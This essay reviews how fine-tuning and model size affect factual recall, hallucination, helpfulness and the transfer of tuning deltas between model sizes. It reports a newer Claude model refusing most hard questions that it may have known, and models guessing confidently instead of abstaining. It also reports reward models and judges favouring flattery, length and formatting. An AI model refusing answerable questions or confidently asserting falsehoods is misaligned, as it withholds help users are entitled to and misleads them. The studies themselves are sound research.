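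Tuning can also change recall without changing the base model. NVIDIA made Nemotron-70B by further tuning Llama 3.1 70B, and it scored as well as a typical open model of about 490B. Meta's 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 scored like typical models of 245B to 295B. The difference is about four points, or a quarter of the gain from a tenfold increase in size.

Refusals can have a much greater effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the calibration line, a 21.5-point drop would correspond to a model about 22 times smaller. But refusals may explain the drop instead, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Li considers it plausible that the newer model still knew many of the facts, though the older model's answers can't prove it. Li therefore treats the scores of models that often refuse as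 lower bounds on what they know.

How often models refuse when they lack an answer varies by developer and generation. For the three hardest tiers, Li calculated the percentage of incorrect or refused responses that were incorrect. It was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. It was 98–99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version, but 3–4% for the smallest GPT-5 models, released later the same year. GPT-4.1 had broad knowledge, with one of the higher recall scores (77.2%), but it almost never abstained when it lacked an answer.

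### Guessing among the leading models in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent AI testing firm, designed the benchmark AA-Omniscience to measure both knowledge and guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question, and encourages companies to train them to do so. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

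The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is this rate multiplied by the share of its responses that were not fully correct, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are false. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

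Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the accuracy and hallucination rates below for the two Google models. For Claude Opus 5.5, it gives a hallucination rate and a net score, which together imply the accuracy. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
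| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

Of the three models, those that answered more questions correctly also gave more wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best recall and gave almost four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy in November and had a hallucination rate of 59%.

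Part of this pattern comes from guessing, because a model that attempts more questions will get some extra ones right. The developers haven't disclosed how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning. Still, how much a model knows is a poor predictor of how many false statements it makes.

A net score also doesn't separate how much a model knows from how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 42 on the previous version of the test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra answered 63% correctly with a rate of 51%. Their scores were almost equal because Astra's more frequent guessing offset its greater knowledge.

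A model's tendency to guess can change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the guessing rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A new release can change both pretraining and fine-tuning, so this isn't a controlled test of either. But additional knowledge can't explain a drop this large, because the rate only counts responses that were not correct.

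### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Experiments with controlled training data show more directly how fine-tuning can make models less factual. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models hallucinated more as the share of new facts in their fine-tuning data increased. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, so they knew exactly which facts a model had seen before.

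The experiment had these steps:

1. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about some of the invented people, which made these facts known to the model.
2. They fine-tuned a baseline model to answer questions about known facts of all four types.
3. They fine-tuned four other models in the same way, except that in each one they replaced all the facts of one type, such as universities, with facts about people the model had never encountered.
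4. They tested every model on a separate group of people, whose facts had been in the pretraining text but not in the fine-tuning questions.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced accuracy on known facts of the same type by more than half. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on the other types and on questions about real people and places.

The overall share of unknown facts mattered less than whether any known facts of the same type remained. When Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the known facts of one type with unknown ones, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts of that type, even a small number of unknown ones caused severe hallucination. The damaged models also gave less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words.

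Dang and colleagues partly repaired the damage with KnownPatch, a method that adds a small number of known facts near the end of fine-tuning. Attention to the name recovered, and hallucination fell substantially. The test facts were never among the fine-tuning examples, so their recovery indicates that the model had kept at least some of them and that fine-tuning had interfered with retrieving them.

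This could matter for emulated fine-tuning because a large base model can have stored every fact in a conversation when a small one lacks many of them. Vicuna's training conversations presumably contain many facts that a 7B model has never stored. Training on them might make the 7B model more likely to answer confidently when it hasn't stored the relevant facts, and this effect would be weaker in the 33B model. The behavior delta from the larger pair would then make a small base model more accurate without giving it any new facts. This could explain why down-scaling recovered some of the factuality gain in the Llama families, but nobody has tested it by measuring how often the 2023 hybrids abstained.

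### Rewarding correct answers can reinforce false statements

Reinforcement learning can create a different problem by reinforcing false statements that a model makes while reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that reason at length before answering and receive a reward if the final answer is correct. The reward increases the probability of the whole response. If a model wrongly places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers the question properly, training still makes the sentence about Arizona more likely.

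Researchers trained six open Qwen and Olmo models on questions from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about specific stories and articles. They extracted false statements from responses that had a correct final answer, and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the model's false statement as one of the options. They then measured how often the model chose that statement before and after the training step that had rewarded it.

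After training, the models chose the rewarded false claims 4.83 percentage points more often on average. They chose false claims from held-out questions, which had received no reward, 0.17 points more often. In the TriviaQA experiments, retracting a claim during the reasoning made a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. When "None of the above" was among the options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training, so they became less likely to abstain.

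The effect was strongest for difficult questions. GRPO, the training algorithm they used, compares several attempts at the same question and weights each by how far its reward is above or below the average. If one of eight attempts is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.65, but if six are correct, each gets about 0.58. Any false statements in a rare success are therefore reinforced more strongly. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one used to derive emulated fine-tuning, reduced the effect by only 0.52 points at the strength they tried.

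These numbers come from a multiple-choice test, in which a false claim became more attractive to the models. They don't measure how often the models would make the claim in conversation, although the probability of generating the claims directly also rose. The same training improved accuracy on new questions, by 3.22 points for TriviaQA and 8.93 for QuALITY after two passes through the data. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would therefore show an improvement in factuality without detecting the false beliefs.

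An obvious remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the final answer and to reward factual statements individually. Several groups have tried this, but Atmakuru and Goyal point out that the checks are resource-intensive and depend on an imperfect verifier. It is also unclear how to score a false statement that the model later retracts, because penalizing it might discourage the trial and error that makes long reasoning useful in mathematics.

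### What remains of the 2023 claim about factuality

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 show roughly how much knowledge and guessing each affect the number of errors. It answered about 17% of the questions wrongly. If it abstained as readily as Gemini 4 Carbon when it lacked the correct answer, its error rate would fall to about 4%, though it would probably also lose some correct guesses. Reducing errors as much through knowledge alone would require raising its accuracy from about 65% to 92%. At Li's average of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, this would take a model about fifty times larger. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the factor of fifty is only illustrative.

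The 2023 claim therefore holds up well for stored knowledge. Recall of obscure facts grows steadily with model size, and three years of better training methods have barely changed how much a model of a given size can recall. The claim is much weaker for factuality, which Mitchell and colleagues measured as the number of false statements in an answer. Fine-tuning affects whether a model retrieves what it has stored and whether it guesses when it can't, and either effect can outweigh a large difference in size.

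## What "fine-tuning scale" and helpfulness mean

The other half of the 2023 finding is that a larger fine-tuning scale makes answers more helpful. In emulated fine-tuning, that scale is the size of the model pair that supplies the behavior delta. Elsewhere, "scaling up fine-tuning" often means using more examples or compute, and people also use the phrase loosely to mean using better examples or training methods. For example, a developer could tune a 7B model on ten times as many conversations, or on better ones, without changing its size.

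### What changed along with model size

Mitchell and colleagues set out to vary only model size, but they used chat models that other groups had already released, so they could not control the data, the number of training steps or the method. Anything the developers did differently for the larger model therefore counts as an effect of scale. Even with identical data, compute would differ, since one pass over the same text takes about ten times as much computation for a 70B model as for a 7B one.

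Llama-2-chat gives the cleanest comparison of the three families, because Falcon's two chat models may have learned from different dialogues. But Meta tuned the two Llama sizes differently. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, describes a stage called rejection sampling, in which a model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model selects the best one, and the developers fine-tune on the selected answers. Meta sampled answers only from the 70B chat model and trained the smaller models on the selected ones. The 7B delta therefore contains some of what the 70B model had learned, which probably makes the two deltas more alike and the measured effect of size smaller.

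The reinforcement learning stage that followed also differed, because Meta set $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.01 for the 7B model and 0.005 for the 70B model. With the same reward, halving $\beta$ squares the factor by which optimal tuning raises the odds of a good answer over a bad one. The 70B delta may therefore have been stronger even if the larger model had not learned better behavior. This is a rough guide, because Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and the models may not have reached the optimum.

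Mitchell and colleagues amplified only the up-scaling delta. Multiplying the 7B behavior delta by a constant would have shown whether a stronger delta alone makes answers more helpful. Liu and colleagues tried this with proxy-tuning on TruthfulQA, using factors from 0.2 to 2. Truthfulness rose with the factor throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger delta made the model decline more questions.

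### Knowledge inside a large pair's delta

A large pair's delta can also carry knowledge, as the earlier down-scaling example about Yo-Yo Ma showed. The invented numbers below work through such a case:

| | 1955 | Paris | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Large fine-tuned model | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned divided by base | 0.029 | 3.52 | 1.00 |
| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
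| Small base times the ratio | 0.017 | 0.704 | 0.200 |
| Down-scaled model, after normalizing | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The large base model already favored Paris by 9 to 1, so it had learned the fact in pretraining. But the down-scaled model's preference for Paris came from the delta, so it would count as an effect of fine-tuning scale.

Fine-tuning raised those odds to about 32 to 1. It could have done so without teaching the model anything about Ma, simply by making it more decisive. Suppose fine-tuning raises the base model's probabilities to a power $k$ and also changes its behavior by some amount $b$, such as a preference for places over years. Apart from a constant, the delta is then

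$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = (k-1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + b$$

The first term is a share of the large base model's log-probabilities. Turning odds of 9 into 32 requires a $k$ of about 1.57, so the delta contains 0.57 of the large base model's log odds between the cities. The down-scaled model's odds in favor of Paris are therefore $9^{0.57}$, or about 3.5.

The delta carries no such knowledge if $k$ is 1, and it shifts probability away from the correct answers if $k$ is below 1. With a $k$ of 0.5, the large fine-tuned model would still favor Paris by 3 to 1, but its delta would make the indifferent small base model favor Boston by 3 to 1. Sharpening in Llama and flattening in Falcon could therefore produce the down-scaled Llama models' positive factuality scores and Falcon's negative ones, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure this.

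Llama-2-chat shows some sign of sharpening. *Llama 2* reports that after reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidate answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. Temperatures above 1 flatten a model's probabilities, so training had presumably made those probabilities sharper.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary chat tuning puts little factual content into a delta. Liu and colleagues looked at which tokens proxy-tuning affected most when they applied a small pair's delta to a 13B Llama 2 base model. In worked solutions to math problems, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, which requires reasoning about what to calculate, and by 0.056 on the right side, which is just the result. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common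 myth". They saw these results as consistent with the view that instruction tuning mainly influences reasoning and style.

However, that delta came from a small pair of models, which had less knowledge to transfer than a 70B pair would. In their experiment on recent events, they did supply facts through tuning, using news articles retrieved for the test questions. The 7B model's delta then raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

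### What the judge of helpfulness rewards

GPT-4 was instructed to give an answer a very low helpfulness score if there was any clear reason for dissatisfaction, so a false statement could lower both the answer's factuality and helpfulness scores.

This overlap cannot explain why the down-scaled models were more helpful than the up-scaled ones. The up-scaled models made fewer errors in five of the six cases, so a judge that rewarded correctness would have narrowed the gap. The overlap may explain part of the down-scaled Llama models' gain over the small chat models, which made more errors. The Falcon hybrids are evidence against a large effect, because they made more errors than the small Falcon chat model but still recovered about two thirds of the helpfulness gain.

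Model judges often tolerate factual errors, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). They altered all of one model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by a model judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while compressing the answers lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

If correctness has only a modest influence on the scores, length and formatting may matter more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers for which the right verdict was a tie. In some pairs, the same content appeared once in markdown, with formatting such as headings and lists, and once in plain prose. In others, one answer was an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Each number below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other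 one, so an unbiased judge would score 0:

| Judge | Bias toward markdown | Bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in at least 73% of them. GPT-4o is the model closest to the judge used in 2023, and it was the least biased of the five. It does less well on long explanatory answers, which are closer to the ELI5 prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 verdicts in which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose a longer answer over the concise one people preferred.

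In 2023, GPT-4 scored each answer alone, which offers some protection because superficial features sway judges less that way than when they compare two answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the weaker of two answers to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of rankings based on separate scores. Mitchell and colleagues had also told GPT-4 that "longer responses are not necessarily better". But on ELI5 with Llama-2, the down-scaled model led the up-scaled one by at most about two points out of 100, and a slight bias could produce that lead without reversing many rankings. Mitchell and colleagues did not report answer lengths.

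The rewards used in fine-tuning can also share the judge's biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models and model judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Model judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a larger model gets better at scoring well on such a reward, a judge with the same biases will rate it as more helpful even if users would not.

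### More examples, better examples and larger models

Raghavendra and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the different meanings of fine-tuning scale. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on math, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. The number of examples rose in steps from 100 to as many as 10,000, and the tests had objective answers. For each model and task, the score $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

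$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3 8B on the math benchmark GSM8K, one fit gives $a = 18.18$ and $b = 7.28$. The curve predicts 47% accuracy after 1,000 examples, and the measured value was 46.5%. The coefficients for the other models give these accuracies:

| | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 10% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-2 13B | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| Llama-2 70B | 44% | 61% | 82% |
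| Llama-3 8B | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Llama-3 70B | 53% | 69% | 86% |

These are values on fitted curves, and the 70B curves were fitted to fewer training runs. Still, model size clearly had a large effect on this task. Llama-2 70B with 100 examples did better than Llama-2 13B with 7,500. This comparison does not isolate fine-tuning scale as emulated fine-tuning defines it, because the larger models were also pretrained at a larger scale. Pretraining can matter a lot even between models of similar size, as the gap between Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B suggests.

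The quality of the examples mattered too. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3 8B on two datasets for IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints. Conifer's prompts contain many such constraints, while those in Dolly, a general set of instructions, do not. On the fitted curves, 100 Conifer examples and 5,000 Dolly examples both give a score of about 46%, while 5,000 Conifer examples give 64%.

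To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept declining as the number of examples grew. The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$ for math) than with format errors ($0.93$). The separate error counts are better evidence than these correlations, which cover only four versions of each model, because both kinds of error fell with training.

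They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the math version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the comparison prompt from LIMA, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24%. A model judge can therefore rate an answer highly for its chatbot style even when the answer is wrong. On the questions that combine two facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

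### Teaching new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. A direct question might ask which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023, and the two-step question would then ask who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version that they had first tuned to reason in steps, using data without any of the new events. Each model then received the events either through further fine-tuning or in the prompt:

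| Percentage correct | Direct, base | Direct, reasoning-tuned | Two-step, base | Two-step, reasoning-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| Fine-tuned on the events | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Event given in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can evidently put usable facts into a model. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose by 25 to 28 points, even though the models had not trained on them. The direct questions are weak evidence, because the models had trained on those same questions and answers.

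Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning tuning makes a model better at learning new facts, but the table only partly supports this. The reasoning-tuned model was ahead before it received any new information, and fine-tuning on the events helped both models about equally on the two-step questions. When the event was in the prompt, the reasoning-tuned model gained 44 points and the base model gained 22. Reasoning tuning thus seems to have improved the model's use of facts in the prompt more than its ability to store new ones.

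### Later work on the amount of fine-tuning

*OpenThoughts* (2025) supports the finding that more examples keep helping, since its reasoning models continued to improve, with some dips and jumps, as the training set grew tenfold from 31,600 examples. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, and that adding more sometimes hurts. The two findings are compatible, because a small set can produce a large gain and still leave room for further training to help. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* objects that critics of the hypothesis treat gains that level off slowly as proof that the base model lacked the capability.

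In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the number of examples from the number of training updates. They tuned the base model Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions and tested it on competition math and graduate-level science questions. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17%. Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples used the same number of updates and gave 39%. Raghavendra and colleagues always made three passes, so more examples also meant more updates. The power law may therefore partly reflect the extra training.

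Much of the benefit of repetition may come from learning to finish an answer. The models finished only 24% of their responses within the length limit after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Whether more training helped also depended on which model wrote the examples. Kopiczko and colleagues increased the training budget fourfold and compared the best results at each budget, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The share of problems solved rose from 55.0% to 66.6% when an 8B model wrote the example solutions, but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% when a 0.6B model wrote them.

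*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that superficial changes are enough to make a base model safe and non-toxic, but that the resulting model still does worse than the fully tuned one on math and TruthfulQA.

### The claim that remains

In the 2023 experiments, adding a larger pair's delta to a small base model produced answers that GPT-4 judged to follow requests better. This is a narrower finding than that scaling up fine-tuning improves helpfulness. The larger network may have the capacity to learn more from the same examples, but its developers may also have tuned it better or more strongly, and its delta may carry some of the large base model's knowledge.

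A new experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would tune both sizes on the same examples with the same penalty, then rescale the small pair's delta until it moves the base model as far as the large pair's does. They would test both deltas on requests that need little factual knowledge and that a program can check, such as IFEval's instructions about format and length. If the large pair's delta still did better, the most likely explanation would be that larger models have more capacity to learn from fine-tuning.

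## Whether a small model's delta works the same way on a larger model

Up-scaling can replace the fine-tuning of a large model only if fine-tuning would have changed the large model's log-probabilities much as it changed the small one's. With $N$ for the large size and $M$ for the small one, a perfect match would mean that, for every possible next token,

$$\log\frac{\pi^N}{\pi^N_{\text{ref}}} = \lambda\,\log\frac{\pi^M}{\pi^M_{\text{ref}}} + \text{constant}$$

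In ordinary up-scaling, Mitchell and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to a different problem and notes that a pair of small models can recover the large target exactly if the relation is linear, but not otherwise. Real models will not meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how much of the benefit of fine-tuning carries over to the larger base model.

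### Proxy-tuning in 2024

Liu and colleagues added the delta of Llama-2-chat 7B to the 13B and 70B base models. Averaged over tests of instruction following, math, toxicity and truthfulness, this closed 91.1% of the gap between the 13B base and chat models, and 88.1% of the gap at 70B.

Some of these gains were easy to get. The 70B base model continued hateful text with more hateful text 67% of the time, while the hybrid and both chat models did so 0% of the time. Any delta that carried over the tendency to decline would recover 100% of that gain. On grade-school math problems, the 70B base model solved 9.6%, the hybrid 32.0% and the 70B chat model 51.8%, so the hybrid recovered 53% of the gain.

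On TruthfulQA, the hybrids answered truthfully more often than the directly tuned chat models, by 92.3% to 85.8% at 70B and 90.5% to 87.3% at 13B. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact. The hybrids' answers were informative slightly less often, so extra caution may explain part of the lead. It can't explain all of it, because the hybrids also gave more answers that were both truthful and informative.

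The AlpacaFarm results, which measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to open-ended requests, fit the 2023 findings less well. The 7B chat model won 82.5% of comparisons, the 70B hybrid 88.0% and the 70B chat model 90.4%. On the 2023 scale, where the small chat model is 0 and the large one is 1, the hybrid scores 0.70. The same combination of Llama-2 models scored 0.31 and 0.40 for helpfulness in 2023. AlpacaFarm used different prompts and scoring from the 2023 tests, and win rates near 90% leave little room to improve, but how much a larger base model adds to helpfulness clearly depends on the test.

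Liu and colleagues also tuned models for single tasks. For trivia questions and math, they used the same training examples at every size, which removes a confounder present in the 2023 experiments. For programming, they used Code Llama models, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code.

| | 70B base | 7B tuned | 70B hybrid | 70B tuned | Recovery rate | Normalized improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
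| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (math) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| CodexEval (code) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| DS-1000 (code) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 0.28 | −0.21 |

The TriviaQA result at 70B is good evidence for the 2023 claim about facts, since a 7B delta achieved almost as much as tuning the 70B model. At 13B, however, the hybrid scored only 0.1 points above the tuned 7B model and 3.7 points below the tuned 13B model.

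Transfer was much worse for code. In three of the four code experiments (two benchmarks at two sizes), the hybrid did worse than the small code model alone. Much of what the 7B model learned about code probably does not carry over as a difference in log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the result to larger general pretraining not helping a model that has already specialized. But the directly tuned 70B model solved 89.2% of the CodexEval problems, 20 points more than the 7B one, so a larger base model does help when it is itself trained on code.

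### Changing the delta's weight at each token

A fixed weight of 1 can be wrong even if the delta favors the right tokens. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises a small model's probability for a token from 0.90 to 0.988, which multiplies its odds by about 9. If the large base model gives that token a probability of 0.50, the same delta raises it to 0.90, a much larger change than in the small model.

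*On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction called Dynamic Logits Fusion. At each token, the method searches for the weight, usually between 0 and 2, that moves the large base model about as far as fine-tuning moved the small one, measured by KL divergence in both directions. It assumes that fine-tuning changes models of different sizes by the same amount at each token, which is a weaker premise than the original. In the example, the weight would fall to about 0.4 and the probability would rise only to 0.71.

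They applied deltas from 1.1B and 7B models to the 13B Llama 2 base model. The base model averaged 29.9 over five benchmarks, and the directly tuned 13B model averaged 47.8.

| Average score | 1.1B delta | 7B delta |
|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model alone | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| Hybrid, fixed weight of 1 | 31.7 | 44.4 |
| Hybrid, weight chosen at each token | 34.9 | 46.1 |

Choosing the weight at each token raised the recovery rate from 81% to 90% for the 7B delta, and from 10% to 28% for the 1.1B delta. Fan and colleagues say their method, using the 7B delta, closes 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is the hybrid's average score divided by the tuned model's. By the same calculation, the 13B base model would close 63% of the gap without any delta.

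With a fixed weight, the 1.1B delta made the 13B base model less accurate on some tests. Accuracy fell from 46.1% to 31.5% on TruthfulQA and from 51.3% to 39.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The variable weight reduced the losses, but both scores stayed below the base model's. Weighting changes only the strength of a delta, so it can't correct one that favors the wrong tokens.

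### Reasoning learned by reinforcement

Chat tuning mixes several kinds of training, so it is hard to know which part of a chat model's delta transfers. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case, using models from the public SimpleRL-Zoo collection that were tuned from Qwen-2.5 base models to solve math problems by reinforcement learning alone. They hypothesized that this training mainly makes existing reasoning habits more frequent, such as checking a result or trying another approach. If so, the changes in probability should be "largely model-size invariant", and a small model's delta should work on a large one.

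A first test used 50 solutions that SimpleRL-32B had written for MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The solutions were fed to the 32B base model token by token, and at 95.2% of positions its most probable next token was the one SimpleRL-32B had chosen. The figures for 7B and 14B were 96.0% and 95.6%. Most of the exceptions were words that begin a check, a correction or a new approach.

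*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found a similar share with a different procedure. A base model writes the solution, but whenever its most probable next token differs from that of its reinforcement-learned version, the procedure uses the reinforcement-learned version's token. These replacements made up 4.0% of all tokens.

These percentages measure how far training moves a model from its own base, and they would be just as high if training changed different tokens at each size. Disagreement on a few percent of tokens is also enough to matter. SimpleRL-32B's MATH500 solutions averaged 659 tokens, so about 31 tokens in each differ from the base model's first choice, and one of them may determine the solution's method. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with a hybrid in place of the base model, agreement rose only from 95.2% to 96.4%, which means the delta removed about a quarter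 of the disagreements.

The main experiments covered six math benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K's grade-school problems to AIME24, a difficult contest for high-school students. The averages below come from the published scores. Each row is a base model, and each column is a source of the delta. Where the two sizes match, the score is for the directly trained model.

| Average score | No delta | 1.5B delta | 7B delta | 14B delta | 32B delta |
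|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 39.6 | 44.5 | 50.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 14B base | 43.3 | 47.1 | 52.0 | 53.5 | not tested |
| 32B base | 45.3 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 58.8 |

Every delta raised the average score of every larger base model. On the 32B base, the average recovery rate was 63.4% with the 7B delta and 84.8% with the 14B delta. With the 1.5B delta, it was about 27% after correcting one entry. The published rate for Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, is 84.1%, but the rate calculated from the scores beside it is 33%.

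Gains this large would be unlikely if deltas from different sizes were unrelated. But the results also conflict with size invariance, because an invariant delta would work equally well whichever model it came from. The 1.5B delta's smaller gains are weak evidence against invariance, because Ouyang and colleagues used a prompt that did not match the one in that model's training, and they attribute the smaller gains to this mismatch. The comparison between the 7B and 14B deltas does not have this problem, and the 14B delta did better on all six benchmarks.

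The 7B delta added nearly the same amount to the 14B and 32B base models (8.7 and 8.4 points), while direct training added 10.2 points at 14B and 13.5 at 32B. The recovery rate was lower at 32B mainly because the larger model gained more from its own training. Much of that additional gain came from AIME24, which has only 30 problems.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the differences in transfer to how similar the deltas are. They treated each delta as a list of numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists from two pairs of models. This is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Recovery rates rose with the similarity. The measure has a technical weakness, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine similarity but not the probabilities. The correlation is also based on only a handful of model pairs.

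Results outside the main experiments are positive but harder to interpret. A delta from an 8B Llama 3.1 model raised the 70B base model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 5.9% to 7.1% on a set of olympiad problems. The 8B model's training included problems from the GSM8K training set, which may explain why the gain on GSM8K was larger. For programming, a 7B delta raised a 14B Qwen model's average over three benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%. Neither experiment included a directly trained large model, so the recovery rate can't be calculated.

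### Recovery rate against normalized improvement

The recovery rate and normalized improvement can differ widely because the first measures the hybrid's gain over the large base model and the second measures its gain over the small tuned model. On AIME24, the 32B base model scored 3.3%, SimpleRL-7B 15.6%, the hybrid of the two 16.4% and SimpleRL-32B 27.6%. The hybrid recovered 13.1 of the 24.3 points between the base model and SimpleRL-32B, or 54%. But SimpleRL-7B alone scored 12.3 points above the base model. The hybrid gained only 0.8 of the 12 points between SimpleRL-7B and SimpleRL-32B, a normalized improvement of 7%.

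In general, let $R$ be the hybrid's recovery rate and $R_s$ the rate that the small tuned model would get on the same scale. Then

$$\text{normalized improvement} = \frac{R - R_s}{1 - R_s}$$

For AIME24, $R$ is 0.54 and $R_s$ is 0.51, so almost all of the hybrid's recovery only brings it level with the small model. If $R_s$ is negative, meaning that the small tuned model is worse than the large base model, the normalized improvement is higher than the recovery rate. This happens on GSM8K. For the 32B base model with the 7B delta, the results are:

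| | Recovery rate | Normalized improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54% | 7% |
| AMC23 (easier contest problems) | 35% | 18% |
| Olympiad problems | 73% | 41% |
| MATH500 | 82% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 50% | 66% |
| Minerva | 87% | 79% |

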